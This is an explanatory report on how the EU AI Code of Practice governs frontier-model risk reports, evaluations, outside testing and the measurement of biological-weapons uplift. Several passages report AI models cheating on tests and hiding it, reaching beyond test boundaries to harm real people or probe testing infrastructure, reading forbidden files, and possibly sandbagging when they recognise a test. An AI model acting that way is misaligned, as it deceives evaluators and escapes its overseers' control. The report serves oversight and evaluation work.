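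Other events can require an earlier update. Suppose that in September the company wants to give Heron new tools and let it reason for longer, which would make it materially more capable. The company must finish a new full assessment and update the report before it offers the change to customers. It must also update the report if a serious incident or near miss gives it reason to think its justification no longer holds.

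Under this timetable, the AI Office can read the Framework months before Heron comes out, but it may first see Heron's full test results on the day of release, or three weeks after it. The provider of a systemic-risk model must decide for itself whether to release the model and then explain that decision, whereas the maker of a new medicine needs approval before selling it.

### What a Model Report contains

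The Model Report is the AI Office's main source of information about a particular model. It has to include:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it, how people use it and which versions are available, with the principles it should follow and the topics on which it should refuse to help;
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which this would stop being true, and an account of how the company made its decision;
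- the risk estimates, including a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model when testers draw out its full abilities;
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, and human scores for comparison where they apply;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards against misuse and theft, and the known limitations of the safeguards against misuse;
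- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ.

The random samples let the AI Office see what the model did, not only its score. A low score on a hacking test might mean the model can't hack, but it might also mean the model refused to try or the test software kept crashing. Five samples are enough to notice a fault that affects most runs. But if the fault affects one run in ten, the chance that all five samples miss it is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Reducing that chance below 1% would take 44 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any test that a company's safety argument depends on.

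The company can't redact the report for the AI Office unless national security law requires it to. This exception might matter a lot for tests of nuclear weapons risks, because the relevant knowledge is often classified.

The public sees much less, because a company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken its safeguards. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of where a model's biological safeguards fail would help attackers. But the rule also lets a company argue that it isn't necessary to publish its reasons for accepting a risk, which are much less likely to help them.

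### Monitoring and responsibility after release

A company can't test every use in advance, so it has to keep gathering information once the model is on the market. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, watching online forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. At the Taskforce's July meeting, the AI Office explained how information about real use can complement pre-release tests. Gathering this information is much easier for a company that runs the model on its own servers than for one that lets people download it.

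The company must also give enough independent external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. If the company learns of a serious incident, it must report the incident to the AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm.

People within the company must be responsible for these duties. The Code distinguishes between overseeing how systemic risk is handled, managing the risks day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently whether it is adequate. A large company can satisfy this part of the Code by following a recommended structure. Under that structure, the executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development, because they could then have to warn about a dangerous model they had promised to release.

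The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) found that the division of responsibilities was the part of this commitment that most needed clarification. The report includes a detailed checklist for companies.

### Who signed, who refused, and what difference it makes

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. An earlier version listed 28, but the companies that no longer appear are little-known. Neither version includes DeepSeek, Alibaba or the other well-known Chinese developers.

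xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In its announcement, which The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes, the company said that it supports AI safety. It objected to other parts of the rules, which it considered harmful to innovation. For cyber and CBRN risks, xAI has therefore made the same commitments as the full signatories.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta said the Code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google also had concerns about innovation, but it signed.

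A company that hasn't signed the Code must show that it meets the four duties through what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". The Commission suggests in its guidelines that the company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain how they still satisfy the Act where they differ. The company could, for example, make release decisions without tiers, but would then have to persuade the AI Office that its method limits the risk of a cyberattack or biological attack as the law requires. CSET expects the Code to indicate how thorough any alternative has to be.

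Refusing to sign may also bring more attention from the regulator. The Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign the Code, according to the French law firm UGGC Avocats (*AI Act*, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). Meta still refused, which suggests that the pressure has limits.

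## How are the evaluations supposed to be carried out?

Signatories use test results to decide which risk tier a model has reached. A careless test, such as one with too few attempts, usually makes a model look safer than it is. Measure 3.2 of the Code's safety chapter contains the general duty to test, and Appendix 3 has most of the detail. CSET considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

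A signatory has to follow Appendix 3 in every full risk assessment, which means at least once before release. The lighter tests it runs at trigger points during development don't have to meet the same standard.

The tests must be at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary, on the Future of Life Institute's page, defines this as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice (the method providers generally accept as best). A company therefore can't justify an outdated test because its competitors use it too.

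### The kinds of test

An evaluation can measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, or what effects it has. For cyberattacks and weapons, ability usually matters most, because the attacker already intends harm. The table lists most of the Code's example methods and the main weakness of each.

| Method | What the testers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
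| Question set | Ask questions with known answers, for example about laboratory practice | Knowing facts is different from being able to use them |
| Task-based evaluation | Give the model a job and some tools, and check whether it succeeds | Test tasks are usually tidier than real ones |
| Red-teaming | Try to make the model do something harmful | Finding nothing may only mean that the testers lacked skill or time |
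| Uplift study | Compare how well people do a task with and without the model | It is slow and expensive, so there are often few participants |
| Simulation | Put the model in an artificial setting, such as a copy of a company's network | The copy leaves things out |
| Model organism | Train a model to have a known fault, then check whether the tests detect it | A deliberate fault may be easier to find than a natural one |
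| Proxy for classified material | Use unclassified problems that need similar skills | Few people can judge how close the match is |

A company can choose among these methods as long as they suit the model and the risk. Starting with the cheap ones makes sense, because a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses probably doesn't need an uplift study. But good answers don't show that the model could guide a beginner through the work, so if the model does well, the company needs to run the expensive tests too.

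Open-ended testing is compulsory. Testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks, looking for unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities, because a fixed test can only find dangers that its designers thought of.

### Valid and reproducible results

Evaluations must have internal validity, meaning the result accurately reflects how the model performs on the test. A score can be wrong if the model saw the answers during training, the testers ran too few attempts, or their software had a bug. The Code suggests large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and close review of what the model did.

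Close reading matters more now that models cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. All five models cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI described one case in which its staff had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. A tester who looked only at the score would have recorded a failure and missed the most important result. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cheating, so the true amount may be higher than reported.

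An evaluation has external validity if its result is a good guide to what would happen outside the test. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The attack was easier because nobody was watching the network for intruders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the models could have done better with better software around them or a bigger budget. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

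These caveats bear on different questions, so they don't cancel out. Because defenders were missing, it is uncertain whether a real company would have stopped the attack. The models can probably do more than they showed, since their budget was limited. The Code suggests that companies record how the test environment differs from the real world, which at least lets the AI Office consider the two questions separately.

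Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave models internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the models used this access to act against real people outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Such controls are necessary, but a model with restricted access may achieve less in a test than it would if a real attacker were using it.

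Tests must also be reproducible, so that other people can repeat them and get consistent results. Scientists normally make this possible by publishing their methods, but publishing a bioweapons test could help attackers, and the answers might end up in the next model's training data. The Code therefore suggests giving the data, code and documentation to the AI Office through a secure channel. This is only one of several ways to show reproducibility, so the AI Office can't count on receiving these materials.

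### Drawing out the model's full ability

Testers can draw out more of a model's abilities by letting it reason for longer, giving it better tools or instructions, fine-tuning it, or building scaffolding (software that steers the model through a long task). The Code calls this elicitation and requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, to minimise the risk that a test understates what the model can do.

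The testers must be at least as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in the company's own risk scenarios. If a scenario involves three criminals attacking hospital software, the testers must be able to get at least as much out of the model as those criminals could. If it involves a foreign intelligence service, the testers need to be much more skilled. A company that writes scenarios only about amateurs therefore lowers the standard for its own tests, so the AI Office should check the scenarios.

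The testers must also test the model in the way customers are likely to use it, for example inside a coding tool that can run programs. If similar models already run inside such tools, the company must test for that use unless it can rule that use out.

The testing team should, as appropriate, get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This is often a "helpful-only" version, which the company hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped, and attackers sometimes get past refusals. The team may also need to see the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its internal calculations, which can both help testers work out why the model failed.

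### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that a model fails a hacking task in all 10 attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
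| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about once in four attempts. Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But a tester who made only 10 attempts with the same model would have about an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

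More attempts are often affordable. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two models that solved Zero Energy, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000 and 300 runs about $50,000. These are small sums for a large AI company, and many criminal groups could afford them.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, a model that lacks some essential piece of knowledge may fail a thousand times for the same reason. The usefulness of repeated attempts also depends on how easily an attacker can check whether each one worked. Someone looking for a flaw in software can run the program on their own computer and know within minutes. In biology, each check may take weeks of laboratory work, so a 2% success rate is much less useful to an attacker.

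### Time, people and safeguards

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and types of test. In this time, the team has to design or adapt the test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. This seems enough to run an existing test on a new model, but very little for a new uplift study, which requires recruiting people and watching them work. However, under the Code, the time should depend on the method and how new it is.

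The evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk being tested. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, three years of work in the field, or having developed a recognised test. The team also needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can spot when a software bug or a refusal has lowered a score.

A company must also test its safeguards to find out whether they work as planned, whether people have got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more its decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against people trying to break it. If a company acknowledges that its model could help make a nerve agent but relies on a filter to block the answers, it needs much better evidence about the filter than a company whose model is weak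 at chemistry.

### Outside testers before release

A signatory must normally have the model tested by independent external evaluators as well as its own staff. The external evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They should get the same kind of access, information, time and resources as an internal team, and the signatory must not store or analyse their tests without permission.

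An evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The Code doesn't forbid the company from paying the evaluator, and a single paid job presumably doesn't make a testing firm dependent. A firm that earns most of its income from one AI company is different, because it could lose that income by writing a harsh report. The company chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office in its Model Report.

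A company doesn't have to use a government institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed AISI for the first time and given the model only to US vetting organisations. The Code doesn't rule this out, as long as the organisations that test a model are qualified and independent, but this choice also lets a company avoid an evaluator that has embarrassed it.

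### Researchers' access after release

Once the model is on the market, independent evaluators get free access to its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, including the chains of thought of both where available. The company can provide this access over the internet, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, and it may not train its models on their tests without permission.

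The company must not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators, for instance by suing them or blocking their accounts because of what they found. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, but it can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A longer delay would probably be justified if evaluators found a working method for removing a model's biological safeguards.

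This protection is valuable because researchers often find flaws by doing things that a company's terms of use forbid. However, it seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so this part of the Code may not protect a researcher who finds the same flaw through an ordinary subscription.

### Two ways to avoid outside testing

A company may skip the external evaluation before release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that went through the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received, or one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must have no reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. It must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company developed that model.

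The comparison has three parts:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) of general ability and of ability relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

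The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could be exempt from outside testing for biology and still need it for cyber offence. If a model is exempt for a risk, the company also does not have to give researchers access for that risk after release.

This kind of exemption makes sense because companies often release smaller and cheaper versions of their models, and there are too few good evaluators to spend weeks on each. A company also can't use the exemption for a model that is clearly more capable than any before it, which is when outside testing matters most.

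The weak point is the allowance for minor increases. The Code doesn't clearly prevent a company from using an exempt model as the reference for the next one, if the company completed the rest of the assessment. If each model were 2% more capable than the last, the tenth successor would be about 22% more capable than the model that outsiders tested. Light benchmarks may also fail to show the difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 has essentially reached the top of ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Two models that score close to 100% may still differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

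The AI Office could close most of this gap by insisting that companies compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested. The Office will see the company's justification in the Model Report, so it can object.

A company can also go ahead without outside testing if it fails to find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, a company could be unable to release a model through no fault of its own. AISI's pause shows that even a well-funded evaluator can suddenly be unavailable for some tests.

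This exception is too wide because the Code doesn't say what terms the company has to offer. Good evaluators may turn down a job that pays badly, allows too little time or prevents them from publishing, and the company could then report that it had found nobody. That claim should rarely be believable from a large company. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of company practices names nine outside organisations that tested OpenAI's GPT-5, or eight without Microsoft, which might not count as independent because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

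### How the companies' testing measures up

The same comparison covers eight companies and relies partly on their own answers to a survey. It shows large differences in outside testing before release:

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest access | Can the testers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, several testing cyber or biological risks | Helpful-only version or base model | 2 to 3 weeks | After company review, or freely if they test the released model |
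| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed, testing cyber and CBRN risks among others | Safety filters switched off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research, testing for misalignment | Early version of the model | Not given | After company review |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only version or base model | More than 5 weeks | After company review |
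| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An academy under a Chinese ministry, testing general safety | Helpful-only version or base model | Not given | Without company approval, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – | – |

Even OpenAI, which named the most testers, gave none of them more than three weeks of continuous access, less than the Code's 20 business days. Evaluators can prepare before their access begins, so the tests may still have been adequate. No company reported letting outsiders examine its model's internal calculations. Anthropic's entry lists outside tests for problems such as deception but none for cyber or biological risks, although the Code requires external evaluation for each risk.

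Reporting on elicitation was worse. The Future of Life Institute found descriptions of elicitation methods from only three of the eight companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once about 22% of the time in 12 attempts, and about 64% of the time in 50. These differences make results hard to compare between companies.

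These models came out before the duties began or during their first year, when the Commission couldn't enforce them, so the comparison is more useful as a starting point than as a list of violations. It covers only what the companies disclosed, and the AI Office may have seen more.

AISI ran Zero Energy, a newer test, with the models' safeguards switched off, as the Code recommends. Anthropic reported that an outside partner found that Mythos 5.1 had used a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, a cautious choice.

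How companies use the results is less clear. thezvi complains that in biology and cyber, Anthropic reports higher scores for each new model and then concludes that the model hasn't reached the next threshold, without making clear what score would have changed that conclusion. The criticism is fair, because the tests are meant to inform a decision about release. Anthropic may give the AI Office a more precise answer in its Model Report, but outsiders can't check.

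### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The Code counts it as deception if the model then deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk.

Models recognising that they are being tested is a growing problem in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's audits found signs that test awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong). According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

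It isn't obvious whether tests make models look better or worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests had made these models look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results remained useful for comparing models.

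A model may also misbehave because it believes that nothing in the test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that during the incident that led to AISI's pause, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

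This applies much less to capability tests, because a model that recognises a hacking test can still solve it. The models that took over Zero Energy showed that they had the necessary skills, whatever they believed about the network. If the testers have ruled out cheating, a success is good evidence of capability.

A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may have been sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperformed. To do that, it needs a reason to underperform as well as awareness that it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks a person could instruct the model to underperform, or the model could choose to do so itself, for example to improve its chances of release.

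So far there is little sign that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being prompted to. AISI had found by December 2025 that models could sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, but a monitor can miss a model that hides its intentions well. Several properties that make models possible to monitor are also weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

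Testers can make sandbagging harder. If they fine-tune a model on similar tasks and reward it for success, it has to keep failing throughout the training to hide what it can do. They can also look for odd patterns, such as a model solving hard problems in ordinary programming but failing easy ones in hacking. After release, a company can check whether customers get better results than its testers did. None of these methods is certain to detect sandbagging, so a company that can't rule it out needs a wider safety margin.

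## How can a model's help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons be measured?

Evaluators have to measure a model's help with biological weapons indirectly, because a successful direct test would produce a weapon. They test whether the model helps with parts of the work, or with harmless work that needs similar skills, and then judge how far the results apply to a real attack. Help with nuclear weapons is even harder to measure, since states keep much of the relevant knowledge secret.

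Evaluators mostly want to know the model's "uplift". In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), this usually means a change in what people can do that results from their access to AI. Somebody who would have found the same answer in a textbook gets no uplift, even if the conversation looks alarming. The paper avoids the label "uplift study" because the label doesn't specify how researchers designed a study or what they were estimating. This ambiguity explains some of the apparent contradictions below.

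The Code covers models that make it easier for beginners to do harm and models that let capable people do more harm. Anthropic has a threshold for each. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

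Evaluators can test for CB-1 by comparing beginners who have the model with beginners who have only the internet. Testing for CB-2 requires experienced scientists, who are scarce and expensive. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

### What the model knows

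Question sets take few resources to run, and evaluators learn more from them if they test more than factual knowledge. For example, troubleshooting questions describe a failed experiment and ask what to change, which a beginner would otherwise have to ask an experienced colleague.

The best-known troubleshooting test in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It was developed by SecureBio, a non-profit that also has a contract to help the AI Office with testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the work, reports in *Latest from the FMF* that the test has 322 questions and includes original photographs and microscope images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures skills that a weapons maker would need without including questions about weapons.

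*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used questions with 4 to 10 statements each, and the person or model had to identify every true one. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time on a question with four statements and about 0.1% on one with ten.

SecureBio gave parts of the test to about three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult any source except AI models and colleagues. Virologists in a laboratory would have more time and could ask colleagues, so a model that beats this score isn't necessarily better than a virologist at work.

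Still, the gap is now very large. Anthropic reports 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, 50% for Opus 4.7, 56% for Mythos 5 and 57% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a 2026 feature, gives 55% to 61% for the latest models and describes this as comparable to teams of top virologists.

Scores from different companies may not be comparable, because a company can leave out part of a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full test but leaves out the 172 that need images, so its result is based on 107 questions. The experts scored 21.1% on these, almost the same as on the whole test, but a model that reads images poorly would score higher on the shorter version.

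Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. All four Claude models above scored more than twice that. The test can still identify a weak model, but a company can no longer learn much from it about whether its next model is more dangerous than its last.

Longer tasks have problems too. Anthropic uses two virology tasks that require planning through many steps, and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn points, and did not treat the model as less capable. That interpretation was cautious and probably right. The drop also shows how much a score near a threshold can depend on writing style.

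### What people can do with the model

Conversations with a model aren't enough to measure how much it helps. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the *New York Times* that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

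An uplift study can test that reply by giving one group the model and another only the internet. If the companies are right, the two groups should do about equally well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study in a laboratory. The table compares it with the study by Zhang and colleagues and with Anthropic's own, much smaller exercises for Mythos 5.

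| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: biology tasks on a computer | 57 novices, 10 without a science background and 47 with a scientific or technical one | Internet only | Accuracy of over 17% with models, about 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues: laboratory work | 153 novices, 77 of them with models | Internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
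| Anthropic: new chemical agents | 10 chemists with PhDs, 7 of them with the model | Internet only | Moderate uplift overall |
| Anthropic: catastrophic biological scenarios | 5 teams of three, all with the model | None described | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, by the teams' own account, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Anthropic: defence against a crop disease | 6 biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

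Zhang and colleagues say novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio. The accuracies they report, about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, differ by a factor of roughly three and a half, which is still a big effect. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%.

The models usually did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. Many participants checked answers they weren't qualified to judge, and some probably replaced right answers with wrong ones. A study of novices can therefore understate how much a model helps someone who simply follows its suggestions.

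On one of the eight sets of tasks, the models made no clear difference. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the problem, and participants without models scored 58%, while those with models scored 53%. One explanation is that much of the help models give comes from finding and summarising the right source. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help.

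The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, though each answered many. Most were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but perhaps also little reason to try hard.

Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The models came from 2025, some from before companies strengthened their biological safeguards, so this figure is a poor guide to current products.

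### What happened in the laboratory

Biology also takes practical skill. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but somebody has to do it without contaminating them.

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Active Site, ran their trial from June to August 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

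The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

Other results favoured the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models completed 21 of these at a higher rate. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

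The trial was too small to measure such a rare outcome reliably. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

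### Were the participants clumsy, or was the advice wrong?

Many people took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down, protects against bioterrorism. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells is more useful than reading about it. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

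Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation. With others at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they went back to the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right materials, which could be done entirely on a computer.

Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempts. Twelve completed the task, a success rate of 41% when measured against those 29. The original analysis measured success against the 56 people whose requests included the right materials, which gave a rate of 21% and made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

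If all 60 had started with the right plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful. But it suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem, and bad advice is much easier to fix than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Only a new trial could show how many more beginners would succeed with them.

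Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that people lump together skills of very different difficulty. Somebody can learn in weeks to measure small volumes of liquid or follow a procedure, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, and point out that high-school students regularly learn laboratory work.

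The trial supports them in part. More than half of the beginners without AI grew cells, a task that experts had thought would depend heavily on personal teaching. However, DNA assembly and virus production were harder than expected. High-school students also have teachers and working equipment, which an attacker would lack.

### From a laboratory task to an attack

An attacker who has a complete virus still has to turn it into a weapon. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker must complete many difficult steps in a row, most of them physical. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. Olvera concludes that help with a few steps leaves the overall odds extremely low.

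The same arithmetic can support more concern. If a model raised the chance of success on three of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would be 0.9^3 × 0.5^4, or about 4.6%. The attacker would still probably fail, but would be almost six times as likely to succeed as before. How much this matters depends on how many people try. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. If almost nobody tries, a sixfold increase would add few successful attacks. But more people may try if the task starts to look feasible.

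The formula also treats the steps as independent and allows only one attempt at each. A patient attacker can try again, which raises the odds of success. Someone without money or a laboratory may fail at every step for the same reason, which lowers them. The trial by Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by leaving out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, but harder by stopping everyone after eight weeks.

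So neither a high VCT score nor a failed laboratory trial shows for certain whether a beginner could carry out an attack. The knowledge tests are better for deciding which models need more testing. The laboratory trials come closer to measuring what a beginner could do, but they are slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, AI companies had replaced the models used in the trial.

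### Help for experts, and for chemists

There is less evidence on experts, and it is arguably more worrying. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, how much a model helps may depend on how much the user already knows. Experts can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Giving a model tools and software for planning can also make it more capable than it is in a chat window.

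Anthropic's crop disease exercise was the strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2. The teams had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams of generalists beat every team of specialists, so the model seemed to make up for missing specialist knowledge. But every team had the model, so the time saved is an estimate rather than a measured comparison with work done without AI.

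Anthropic also tests models on harmless design problems. In one, Mythos 5 used measurements of some RNA sequences to predict how well others would work. It scored above the 90th percentile of 57 people from the top of the American job market. The data are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic regards this skill as necessary for designing a new biological weapon but not enough on its own.

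Based on several weaknesses, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced new ideas, and it carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Nobody had tested its biological designs in a laboratory, so the evaluators couldn't tell whether the designs would work.

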